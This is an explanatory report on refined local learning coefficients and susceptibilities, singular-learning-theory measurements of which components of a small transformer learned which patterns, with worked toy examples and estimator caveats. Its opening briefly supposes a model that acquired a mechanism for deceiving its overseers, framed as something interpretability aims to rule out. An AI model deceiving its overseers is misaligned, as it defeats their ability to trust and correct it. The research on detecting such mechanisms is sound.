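# Refined learning coefficients and susceptibilities as evidence of what a model's components learned

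## Background: measuring a trained network by the shape of its loss

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that deals with models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Since 2023, a fairly small group of researchers has used the theory to build measurements of trained networks. This report covers two families of these measurements: refined learning coefficients (2024) and susceptibilities (2025). Researchers use both to study which components of a model take shape in response to which structure in its training data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) opens with this question.

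Finding the part of a network that handles closing brackets shows that a mechanism is present. People who worry about dangerous AI systems would often rather show that one is absent, for instance that a model never acquired a mechanism for deceiving its overseers. Watching the model's behaviour cannot settle that, because the mechanism may not have run. Whether measurements made on the weights, such as refined learning coefficients and susceptibilities, could do better depends on exactly what they measure.

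A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns text into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one per cent. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a fresh sample of text. The samples come from the training distribution, which has particular proportions of code, news and other kinds of text.

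Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head computes how much attention to give that position and each earlier one. It then copies information from the positions that score highly into a running record, where later layers can use it. Heads are convenient units to study because each head's weights form separate blocks and researchers have found many heads with recognisable functions.

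For a fixed training distribution, every setting of the weights has a loss, so the loss forms a surface over the space of all settings, and training ends somewhere low on it. Singular learning theory studies the shape of the surface around such a low point, especially its degeneracy, meaning that the weights can change in some directions without changing the loss. Degeneracy arises easily. If one part of a network multiplies a signal by 2 and the next part multiplies it by 3, changing those factors to 4 and 1.5 leaves their product, and therefore the loss, the same.

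### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned degeneracy into a number by way of volume. Take a setting of the weights where the loss has a local minimum and draw a small ball around it. Collect all the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance t, and call the volume of this set V(t). As t falls towards zero the set shrinks, and near zero it shrinks as a power of t:

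V(t) ≈ c · t^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and c is a constant. The full formula also includes a power of log(1/t), which varies too slowly to alter λ. When the LLC is low, the volume shrinks slowly, and many nearby settings do almost as well as the trained one even at a strict tolerance.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v². The weight settings with loss below t fill a disc of radius √t, whose area is πt. The exponent of t is 1, so the LLC is 1, and each weight contributes one half.

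Suppose instead that the loss is (u + v)². It is zero along the line v = −u, and the settings with loss below t fill a strip around that line. As t falls, the strip's length inside the ball hardly changes, while its width shrinks in proportion to √t. The area therefore scales as t^(1/2), and the LLC is 1/2. Both weights affect the loss, since changing either one alone from a point on the line raises it. The loss stays at zero only if u and v change by the same amount in opposite directions.

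With a single weight u and a loss of u⁴, the settings with loss below t form an interval from −t^(1/4) to t^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. For a loss of u², it would be 1/2. The loss u⁴ still has its minimum at a single point, but it is so flat there that small movements barely raise it, and the lower LLC reflects this partial degeneracy. If t falls by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks 100-fold, the strip 10-fold and the interval only about 3-fold.

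The LLC, λ, is also the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that halve an already small error. Picking out a region that makes up a fraction 1/2^k of a larger one takes k bits. Halving the tolerance t leaves a fraction V(t/2)/V(t) of the old set, and for small t this fraction is 1/2^λ. The LLC is one bit for u² + v², half a bit for (u + v)² and a quarter of a bit for u⁴.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, warn against picturing the LLC as the width of a valley. A loss of a·u² + b·v² has an LLC of 1 for any positive a and b. A steep bowl and a shallow one hold different volumes at any given tolerance, but both volumes shrink at the same rate as the tolerance falls. Under the exact definition, a weight with a tiny quadratic effect on the loss therefore adds as much to the LLC as a weight with a large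 one.

### Why the coefficient measures complexity

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters. When the loss is quadratic in every direction, the LLC equals half the number of weights. A weight that has no effect subtracts 1/2 from this total, and a weight that enters only at the fourth power subtracts 1/4, so the LLC is a parameter count in which some weights count for less than others. Lau and colleagues wanted such a count because the number of parameters measures complexity poorly for neural networks. Engineers can often delete many weights from a trained network, or train a much smaller network to copy it, and lose little performance.

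A deeper justification comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. In Bayesian statistics, one spreads probability over all settings of the weights and updates it as data arrive. Watanabe showed that after n samples the probability concentrates where, to leading order, n·L + λ·log n is smallest. Here L is the loss at the local minimum and λ is its learning coefficient. In classical models, λ is half the number of parameters. As n grows, differences in loss matter more relative to differences in complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss lower by 0.001 than another but a λ higher by 10. With 10,000 samples, its lower loss reduces the sum by 10 and its higher λ adds about 92, so the simpler solution is favored. With a million samples, the reduction is 1,000 and the addition is about 138, so the more complex solution is favored.

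Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the minimum, so it does not depend on superficial choices of parameterization. Unlike a parameter count, the LLC also depends on the data distribution, so the same weights can have one coefficient on English prose and another on computer code.

Nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by drawing random weights near the trained ones and recording how much the loss rises on average. They found the estimator accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the true coefficient. They also tested it on ResNet18, an image classifier for which no true value was available. The estimates fell when they raised the learning rate or the momentum, or made the training batches smaller. These changes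 also improved accuracy on unseen images, although most runs ended with a training loss close to zero. The estimates therefore reflected a difference between networks that the training loss no longer showed. An independent team uses the same definition in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), but for its own work it prefers a different measure of local volume, which takes fewer samples and also applies far from a minimum.

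Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, but these networks learn by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the space of weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual way to connect the two, which is to treat the neighbourhood of the trained weights as a small Bayesian model and study the network through that model. The support for this step is mostly experimental, and Hoogland and colleagues grant that the general connection between the two kinds of learning is not yet understood. For now, any claim about what an LLC reveals in a real network has to rest on experiments with real networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues approach the theory of training from a different direction. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), they count this work among the serious attempts at such a theory and note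 its Bayesian emphasis.

### A small model with known parts

Many of those experiments come from Timaeus and its collaborators at the University of Melbourne. Timaeus is a research organisation that began in October 2023 and applies singular learning theory to AI safety. In 2026 its leaders joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to found Resolution, a larger nonprofit. So the people who devised the measurements have also produced much of the evidence for them, which is a reason to look closely at tests by outsiders.

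The shared test model is a small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained, with two layers of eight attention heads each. Following earlier interpretability work, they left out the multilayer perceptrons, the other main component of an ordinary transformer. Each head consists almost entirely of four 256-by-32 matrices, or about 33,000 weights, so the sixteen heads together hold roughly a sixth of the model's 3,355,016 weights. Most of the other weights convert tokens into vectors and back. They trained the model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, using a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens.

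Wang and colleagues sorted the heads by what they do at the end of training. They label each head by layer and position, counting from zero, so 1:5 is the sixth head of the second layer. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and 0:5 attends to the current token. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. The other eleven are multigram heads, which help to predict common token sequences, including ones with gaps such as "prevent … from". Three of these (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) specialise in bracket-matching in a broad sense, helping the model to close parentheses and quotation marks or to supply "nor" after "neither".

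Much later work uses induction as a test case. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and "Ada" comes up again some lines later. A previous-token head in the lower layer has already recorded, at the position of "Quill", that the token before it was "Ada". When "Ada" recurs, an induction head in the upper layer finds the position with that record and raises the probability of "Quill". This works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. Because heads in different layers have to work together, researchers call the mechanism an induction circuit. It is a typical learned structure, meaning an internal mechanism that is acquired in training and produces a specific behaviour.

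Some of the labels have stronger evidence than others. Wang and colleagues first identified the previous-token and induction heads, using scores from earlier research, and classed nearly all the rest as multigram heads. To see what a head does, they used ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and observing how the predictions change. They replaced each head's output with its average, searched 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and ran an automatic check for known patterns. Bracket-matching explained 98% of these tokens for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7. They labeled a head by the pattern that explained the largest share, even when that share was well under half, and then inspected the examples by hand. This makes 1:5 a good reference point for testing a new measurement and 0:7 a weaker one.

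A model's training history is as useful as its final state. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the whole network's LLC at many points during training and looked for plateaus, where the curve briefly levels off. They treated the plateaus as boundaries between stages, then separately checked what had changed in each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns bigram statistics, the best guess from the current token alone |
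| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens, and information about position begins to matter |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form, while the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model begins to use earlier context to predict later tokens |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The match between plateaus and developments is good evidence that the LLC responds to something real, because the researchers drew the boundaries from the LLC curve alone and found similar stages when they retrained the model from other random starting points. The match is only in timing, however, and they do not claim to have shown a causal link. The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training has not reached, but they applied the estimator anyway and obtained stable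 values. Nobody has fully explained the fall in LM3. In a one-layer version of the model, the same early change in behaviour also came at step 900, but at the second plateau of the LLC curve instead of the first, and the researchers did not investigate why.

The heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to read from and write to a common part of the running record during LM2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. A structure can therefore be forming while behavioural tests find nothing. The LLC of the whole network is also poorly suited to detecting such a structure, so a lack of visible change in it is weak evidence of absence. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out in it. A mechanism confined to one head and useful on a small share of text could easily be lost in a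 total over three million weights. Refined coefficients narrow the measurement to a single component or a chosen dataset, and susceptibilities track how a component responds when the data shift slightly.

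## Restricting the coefficient to one component or one dataset

Wang and colleagues still define the LLC as the rate at which a volume shrinks, but they let the researcher choose which weights can vary and which data are used to compute the loss.

Split the weights into two groups. V holds the weights of the component under study, for example the 33,000 weights of one attention head, and U holds all the others. The trained weights are then a pair, (u*, v*). Freeze U at u*. Pick a data distribution q′, which may be the training distribution q or something quite different, and let L′(u, v) be the average loss on it. Then measure the volume of the settings of V near v* whose loss exceeds the trained loss by less than a tolerance t:

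vol(t) = volume of { v near v* : L′(u*, v) − L′(u*, v*) < t }

The refined coefficient is the rate at which this volume shrinks:

λ(V, q′) = −log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ], in the limit as t goes to 0

Like the full LLC, the refined LLC is the number of extra bits needed to halve a small error, but only the weights in V may change. It is called the weight-refined LLC when V is a single component and q′ is the training distribution, and the data-refined LLC when V contains every weight and q′ is some other dataset. Researchers can also combine the two restrictions, for instance to measure how tightly computer code constrains one head.

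A head still has some degeneracy of its own under this definition. It uses its four matrices in two pairs, and only the product of each pair affects the output. Applying any invertible 32-by-32 transformation to one matrix and undoing it in its partner, such as doubling one and halving the other, therefore leaves the output unchanged. This makes about 2,000 of the head's 33,000 directions free on any data, so its coefficient cannot exceed roughly 15,400. Changes in the head that only weights elsewhere could cancel add no degeneracy, because freezing U prevents the cancellation.

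### A model with three weights

A toy model with weights a, b and c illustrates the effect of freezing. Training has brought the weights to (1, 1, 0). Half of the training data come from source 1, where the loss is (ab − 1)², and half from source 2, where the loss is c². The weights a and b resemble two components in series because the loss depends only on their product.

When all three weights can vary, the loss on the mixture is ½(ab − 1)² + ½c². It is zero along the curve ab = 1, c = 0, so at the trained point the loss is flat in one direction and rises quadratically in the other two. Each of those two contributes 1/2, so the LLC is 1. With b and c frozen, the loss becomes ½(a − 1)², which has no flat direction, and the weight-refined LLC of a is 1/2. By symmetry, b also gets 1/2. If a and b can both vary, the pair gets 1/2 as well, because the loss is flat along the curve ab = 1 and rises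 quadratically in only one direction.

| Weights free to move | Mixture of both sources | Source 1 only | Source 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a and b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| c | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The values for separate weights do not sum to the value for the whole model. On the mixture, a, b and c have 1/2 each, for a total of 3/2, while the whole model has 1. The total is higher because it counts the constraint on the product of a and b twice, once for each weight. The weight-refined LLCs of sixteen heads therefore can't be treated as shares of the network's LLC.

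The sum can also be too low. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of a model whose output is a + b − ab, with both weights at 1 and a target output of 1. While b stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever value a takes, so a alone has a coefficient of exactly 0, and the same is true of b. But the output changes if both weights move away from 1, and the pair has a coefficient of 1/2. Two components that can substitute for each other may therefore each have a weight-refined LLC of zero, even if removing both would damage the model.

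The columns for single sources show why data refinement is attractive. The weight c has a coefficient of 0 on source 1, because changing c doesn't affect the loss there, and 1/2 on source 2. Comparing which coefficients are zero across datasets would show which data constrain which component. However, someone who measured only on source 1 would miss what c had learned from source 2.

The exact coefficients depend on which sources are in the mixture, not on their shares. If source 2 made up 1% of the data instead of half, every entry in the table would stay the same. Ji and colleagues state a general version for a loss that measures how far predictions move from those of the trained model. Two data distributions give the same exact coefficient if the probabilities they assign to each input differ by at most some fixed factor. Narrowing a mixture to one of its sources can lower the exact coefficient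 but cannot raise it, as long as the trained weights are at a minimum for each source. Weights with low loss on the whole mixture must have fairly low loss on each source, so the volume of low-loss weights shrinks no faster for one source than for the mixture. Estimates do not obey this rule, because of how researchers compute them.

### From volumes to an average loss

The estimator draws weights at random with probability proportional to exp(−nβ · excess loss), where the excess loss is the loss minus its value at the trained weights. If the volume within tolerance t follows the power law t^λ, the excess loss t of these draws has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) · exp(−nβt), whose mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore recovers λ without computing a volume.

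Here n is a number of data samples and β is an inverse temperature. Only their product affects the draws, and a larger nβ confines them to lower losses. The steepness of the valley doesn't change the average excess loss, because draws in a steeper valley stay closer to the bottom by exactly enough to compensate.

If some directions are free, nothing in this scheme stops the draws from drifting along them to distant parts of weight space. The local posterior therefore adds a penalty for distance from the trained weights:

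p(v) ∝ exp( −nβ · L′(u*, v) − (γ/2) · ‖v − v*‖² )

The penalty acts like a spring of strength γ. Sampling exactly from this distribution is infeasible for a network, so Wang and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary training with added noise. One run, called a chain, goes as follows.

1. Start at the trained weights, take a random batch of data from q′, and compute the gradient of the loss on that batch.
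2. Move the weights by −(ε/2) · [nβ · gradient + γ · (v − v*)] plus random noise of variance ε, where ε is the step size. Apply only the part of the move that falls on V and leave U alone.
3. Record the loss, take a new batch from q′, and repeat.
4. At the end, average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at the trained weights, and multiply by nβ.

Step 2 implements weight refinement by discarding the update for every weight outside the component, which takes almost no work to program. Data refinement is done through the batches, which the program uses to compute both the gradients and the recorded losses.

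For the small transformer, Wang and colleagues set the step size to 0.001, nβ to 30 and γ to 200. They ran 4 chains of 200 draws each, with no burn-in period. These 800 draws can be enough even in a space of 33,000 dimensions, because they needed only the average of one number, the loss. At these settings the spring removes a tenth of any displacement at every step, so a weight that doesn't affect the loss soon fluctuates about 0.07 to either side of its trained value. Whether that is local depends on the size of the weights. Ji and colleagues found that in a much larger model, standard settings moved each weight by several times its usual magnitude.

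An nβ of 30 is far below the value in the theory. Watanabe proved that the estimate is correct on average, in the limit of many samples, if β is proportional to 1/log n. With a constant of 1, nβ is n/log n, which equals 30 when n is about 150 but is over 300,000 for the 5 million stretches of text in this model's training run. A low nβ lets the draws reach higher losses, so the estimate describes the surface at a coarser scale than the limit in the definition. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out another mismatch with the theory. The theorem assumes a bounded region of weights, and the spring does not provide one.

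### What the settings do to the estimate

The influence of nβ and γ can be worked out exactly when the loss is quadratic. Take one direction x with loss ½μx², where μ is the curvature. The local posterior along x is proportional to exp(−½(nβμ + γ)x²), a bell curve with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The average excess loss is half the curvature times this variance. Multiply by nβ, sum over all directions, and the result is the formula that Ji and colleagues also derive:

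estimate = ½ · Σ nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

Without the spring, each curved direction would contribute exactly 1/2. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction of curvature 10 contributes ½ · 300/500 = 0.30. A direction of curvature γ/(nβ), or about 6.7, contributes 1/4, half of what it would without the spring.

Ji and colleagues also give a formula for a finite SGLD run that starts at the minimum of a quadratic loss and uses exact gradients. The table shows the results of both formulas for the 2024 settings, assuming the chain records the loss at each of its 200 steps.

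| Curvature of the direction | Exact coefficient | Average over the local posterior | Average over an SGLD chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 2.3 |

The starting point and the missing burn-in matter little here, because the strong spring makes the chain settle within a few steps. The step size matters much more. At a curvature of 100, each step carries the chain past the minimum and partway up the other side, so its samples spread more widely than the local posterior. Above a curvature of about 127, the swings grow without limit. With a step a hundred times smaller, the chain barely leaves the trained weights in 200 steps, and a direction of curvature 10 contributes only 0.11.

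A real loss surface is not quadratic everywhere, and steep directions may level off before a chain can diverge. But steep directions do occur. Wang and colleagues estimated that the largest curvature of the whole network's loss peaked at about 5,000 during training, though it was much lower most of the time. So it isn't safe to treat a head's estimate as half the number of directions that matter.

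A direction with curvature well below 6.7 contributes about 0.075 times that curvature to the estimate, so a hundred shallow directions contribute in proportion to their total curvature. The exact coefficient does not depend on the size of the curvature, as long as there is some. At these settings, a small estimate can mean either that few directions affect the loss or that many affect it weakly.

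The formula underestimates the coefficient most for rare patterns. The loss is an average over tokens, so a pattern that occurs in 1% of the text has its curvature divided by 100. On source 2 alone, the weight c in the toy model has curvature 2 and the formula gives 0.12. In the half-and-half mixture, the curvature is 1 and the formula gives 0.07. If source 2 makes up 1% of the mixture, the formula gives 0.0015. The exact coefficient is 1/2 in all three cases.

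The same arithmetic shows why refining the data is useful in practice even where it would not change the exact coefficient. Measuring on text that is full of a pattern amplifies the directions used for that pattern. The arithmetic also explains how a head's estimate can rise when researchers narrow the data to one source, although the exact coefficient could only stay the same or fall. Such a rise means that the head's weights affect the loss more strongly on the narrower data, not that more of them are in use.

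Wang and colleagues rely on the order of their estimates rather than their size. If one head's estimate is higher than another's, they expect its true coefficient to be higher too. The quadratic formula shows how this could fail. A component with 100 directions of curvature 0.1 has an exact coefficient of 50 but an estimate of 0.74, which is lower than the estimate of 1.4 for a component with three directions of curvature 100 and an exact coefficient of 1.5. The order is safer between heads with a similar spread of curvatures, or for one head at two neighbouring points in training, but only if the settings stay the same.

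### When the trained weights are not at a minimum

Everything so far assumes that the trained weights are a local minimum of the loss in question. A network in the middle of training does not meet this condition, and Wang and colleagues note that there is no clear way to check whether any given network does.

Data refinement adds its own difficulty because training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, and the weights that are best for the mixture are seldom best for each source. A head that handles both prose and code could probably do a little better on code if prose did not matter. The more q′ differs from the training distribution, the more the trained weights could probably be improved for q′.

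The estimate can then become negative. Suppose that along one direction of curvature 1 the best setting for q′ lies 0.2 away from the trained weight. The draws drift towards it, their average loss falls below the loss at the trained weight, and at the 2024 settings the estimate is −0.08 instead of 0.07. If the best setting lies about 0.13 away, the decrease in loss from drifting cancels the increase from the noise and the estimate is zero, even though the loss depends on this weight as much as before. A researcher can tell from a negative value that something is wrong, but can't distinguish a zero produced by cancellation from the zero of a weight that has no effect.

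Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the loss. Their loss measures how far the altered model's predictions diverge from those of the trained model, on whatever inputs they choose. This divergence is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so the trained weights are always a minimum. Their version of the coefficient therefore measures how tightly the model's current predictions constrain its weights, whether or not those predictions fit the data.

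### Checks against exact values

Nobody can calculate the true learning coefficient of a transformer, so it is hard to tell how accurate the sampler is in a real network. The best substitute is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear steps in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the loss surface is complicated because a change in one matrix can be offset by changes in the others in many ways, as with a and b in the toy model. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest learning coefficient among the minima of such a network.

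Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated many random deep linear networks, gave some of the matrices random ranks to make the weights more realistic, and compared SGLD estimates with Aoyagi's formula. The two agreed closely across several orders of magnitude, up to 100 million weights. They still agreed when ordinary training had to find the minimum first, as it must for any real network. However, the formula gives the smallest coefficient over all minima, while each estimate came from one randomly chosen minimum. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but could not be sure.

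Furman and Lau also ran two checks on small nonlinear networks. In the first, SGLD gave nearly the same estimates as a slower standard sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. They used a network with two hidden layers of twenty units and datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples. In the second, they multiplied the weights of one layer by a factor and divided those of the next by the same factor, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The estimate stayed constant, as it should, while the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, but only after they adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling. Neither check compares the estimates with a known true value, and Furman and Lau leave open how accurate the estimates are for nonlinear networks until mathematicians can calculate more exact coefficients.

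Much of their paper is practical advice. Too small a step or too short a run makes the estimate too low, while too large a step makes it too high or causes the chain to diverge. They recommend running each chain until the loss stops rising and discarding everything before that point, since the estimate can be far too low even when the loss is rising only gently over a long stretch. They also recommend retuning the step size for each model size.

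Hitchcock and Hoogland resolved the remaining problem by using later mathematical results to generate minima of deep linear networks whose own exact coefficients they could calculate. Some minima were the most degenerate points of their network, in models of up to 100 million weights. Others were more typical points, which they limited to models of up to about 10,000 weights because the exact calculation becomes too slow beyond that. They then tested plain SGLD and four related samplers.

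Plain SGLD performed worse than the earlier work had suggested. In the main example, the most degenerate points of networks with about 10 million weights, its average error was close to zero only at step sizes where a substantial fraction of the runs diverged. Its estimates were accurate at typical points but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. When components are compared, this error exaggerates the difference between a degenerate component and a less degenerate one.

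RMSProp-SGLD performed best. It gives each weight its own step size according to how large that weight's recent gradients have been. Its estimates were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less, although they tended to be too high at typical points. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested the claim about order directly, by counting how often two estimates were in the same order as the two true values. RMSProp-SGLD and a similar adaptive method got the order right more often than plain SGLD, and over more step sizes. A good sampler can therefore largely preserve the order in these networks, but the order of the estimates still depends on the sampler and its settings.

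The successful tests on deep linear networks did not cover one kind of degeneracy. In these networks, the exact coefficient is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. This rule fails if the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance along some direction, because that direction should count for 1/4 instead of 1/2. Transformers may well contain such directions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland caution against applying the results to other networks without allowing for them.

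The known proofs of SGLD's correctness assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows much faster than that and the proofs don't apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the sampler's success near a minimum an unexplained empirical fact. *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) is a software library for estimating both LLCs and susceptibilities. On a page for the library, Timaeus listed as a known issue that LLC estimation is "currently more of an art than a science".

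Hitchcock and Hoogland's last test used a language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer. They tracked the weight-refined LLC of individual heads through training. No true values exist for this model, so they could compare the samplers only for stability. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves and plain SGLD did not. They also found that when the step size is too large, RMSProp-SGLD returns no number, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong one. Wang and colleagues used plain SGLD for their 2024 measurements, so a pattern in those measurements deserves more trust if it also appears with an independent method, such as ablation.

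## What refined coefficients showed in a two-layer transformer

Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined LLC of every head in the small transformer at many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The estimates give each head a curve showing how tightly the loss constrained its weights as training went on. The researchers report that heads with different functions have different curves and that changing the data separates two heads that otherwise look alike. They also used the curves to find a circuit that nobody had described before.

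### Different types of head follow different curves

Early in training the heads' curves look much the same. They then spread apart, but the curves for heads of the same type keep similar heights and shapes and peak at similar times. The estimates stay below 100, far under the theoretical limit for a head, because at the settings used most directions contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

To check the visual impression, Wang and colleagues used K-means, which treats each curve as a list of numbers and groups the lists that are closest together. They also tried three other clustering algorithms, which gave mostly the same groups. With two groups in layer 1, the algorithms put the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 in one and the six multigram heads in the other. With four groups, the multigram heads split into three pairs. One pair is 1:3 and 1:5, the layer's two bracket-matching heads. The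 other two pairs match no obvious difference in what the heads do.

Eight heads contain 28 possible pairs, so a random split into two and six would have a 1 in 28 chance of separating the induction heads from the rest. The finer match is weaker evidence, because 3 of the 15 ways to divide six heads into pairs put 1:3 and 1:5 together, a 1 in 5 chance.

The groups match the head types less closely in layer 0, which has three types. When the heads are divided into three groups, some algorithms put the multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token heads. Others put 0:0 in its own group and the current-token head with the previous-token heads. Head 0:0 developed unusually. At step 8,500 it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and only later did it become an ordinary multigram head. The algorithms may therefore have detected a real difference that the final labels leave out.

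The researcher has to tell these algorithms how many groups to form. Wang and colleagues chose the number by eye because the standard scores for clustering quality gave no useful guidance with only eight curves per layer. They also joined each head's curve on the Pile to its curve on computer code before clustering. Induction patterns are common in code, so the code curves probably helped distinguish the induction heads.

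The head types come from other methods, which makes the comparison meaningful, but the finer labels are shaky. For 1:3, bracket-matching accounted for 43% of the affected tokens, not far ahead of sequences with gaps at 33%. The automatic check tested for bracket-matching before sequences with gaps, so a token that fitted both counted only as bracket-matching. Wang and colleagues also compiled part of the list of gapped phrases by reading the affected tokens. A slightly different check could have given 1:3 another label, and it would then no longer have matched 1:5. The split between induction heads and the rest does not have this problem, because it rests on established induction scores.

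In layer 1, heads whose curves end higher tend to have memorised more multigrams. The induction and bracket-matching heads, whose behaviour follows a short rule, have lower final values. This fits interpreting the coefficient as a number of bits, since a long list of phrases takes more bits to specify than a short rule. Wang and colleagues estimated how many multigrams each head had memorised by counting the distinct patterns among its 1,000 most affected tokens. The count therefore measures the variety of the head's strongest effects and omits any weaker patterns it has stored.

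Another explanation fits these values equally well. At the settings used, shallow directions add to the estimate in proportion to their curvature, so a head gets a high value if the average loss depends heavily on it, whether it stores many phrases or uses a few very often. Separating the two explanations would require heads that matter equally to the loss but store very different numbers of phrases, and the six multigram heads are unlikely to include such a set.

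Under either explanation, a head with a low value may still have learned something important. The induction heads implement the model's best-known mechanism for using earlier context, yet they have lower values than heads that complete stock phrases.

### One induction head leans towards code

At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, have nearly identical weight-refined LLCs on the Pile. Wang and colleagues then measured every head on a dataset of code from GitHub. They expected lower values for heads specialised in multigrams that are uncommon in code, and higher values for induction heads, because code keeps repeating variable names and syntax. The results matched both expectations. On the code dataset, 1:6 also had a significantly higher value than 1:7.

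They predicted from this gap that 1:6 had specialised in the repeated patterns typical of code. They tested this by ablating each head and looking at the contexts where the loss rose most. The contexts for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 contained more ordinary language. This is a fair test because the prediction could have failed and ablation alters a head's output instead of its weights. But it relies on reading extreme cases and doesn't count how often each head helps with code.

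Wang and colleagues interpret a head's refined coefficient on code as the information the head contains about the training patterns that occur in code. The rise for the induction heads does not fit this interpretation, since a head cannot contain more information about part of the training data than about all of it. The coefficients more likely rise because induction patterns make up a larger share of code, so these heads' weights affect the loss more strongly there. The gap between 1:6 and 1:7 is therefore evidence that predictions on code depend more on 1:6, but not that 1:6 contains more structure.

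The curves on code also suggest when each head formed. The curve for 1:7 peaks several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. Wang and colleagues compared the timing of these peaks with a behavioural measure, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. This difference becomes more negative as the model learns to use earlier context. With 1:7 ablated, most of the remaining improvement should come from 1:6, and it appeared at about the time 1:6's curve peaked. When they ablated 1:6 instead, the remaining improvement appeared at about the time of 1:7's peak. When they let the weights of both heads vary together, the curve peaked as the intact model stopped improving on this measure. These matches in timing are stronger evidence than the selected examples, because the behavioural measure doesn't depend on choosing which contexts to show.

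Changing the data without singling out a component was much less informative. Wang and colleagues computed the whole model's LLC on encyclopedia articles, simple stories, scientific abstracts from four fields, and several human and programming languages. Except for the programming languages, the curves look like the Pile curve shifted up or down. On some datasets, the fall in stage LM3 nearly vanished. They suspected this was due less to the data than to a change in nβ from 23 to 30 since the earlier study. If they are right, a modest change in one setting can blur the boundary between two stages.

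### A circuit for nested brackets

A one-layer transformer can learn many short multigrams, but it has no second layer to build on the first. The two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until about stage LM3. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if heads in different layers learn to work together on harder multigrams, they should start around LM3. This might also displace simpler multigrams that single heads had stored.

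To look for this displacement, they trained a one-layer transformer in the same way and used its predictions in place of real next tokens. The loss then measures how far the two-layer model's predictions differ from the one-layer model's on the same text. They read a head's coefficient on this loss as the amount of information the head holds about simple multigrams.

Early in training, these coefficients follow the ordinary ones. In LM3 they begin to fall in the layer 0 multigram heads and rise in layer 1. A relative fall was easy to explain for the previous-token and induction heads, which start with simple multigrams and later take on other work. The fall in the layer 0 multigram heads was surprising because ablation indicated that they worked mainly on multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that these heads had stopped making some predictions themselves and started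 passing information to layer 1.

The fall has another possible cause. Once the two-layer model's predictions diverge from the one-layer model's, its weights are no longer at a minimum of the loss that compares the two, which can lower the estimate even if no head has forgotten anything. This alone would not explain why the layers' estimates moved in opposite directions, but it makes the curves weak evidence of forgetting.

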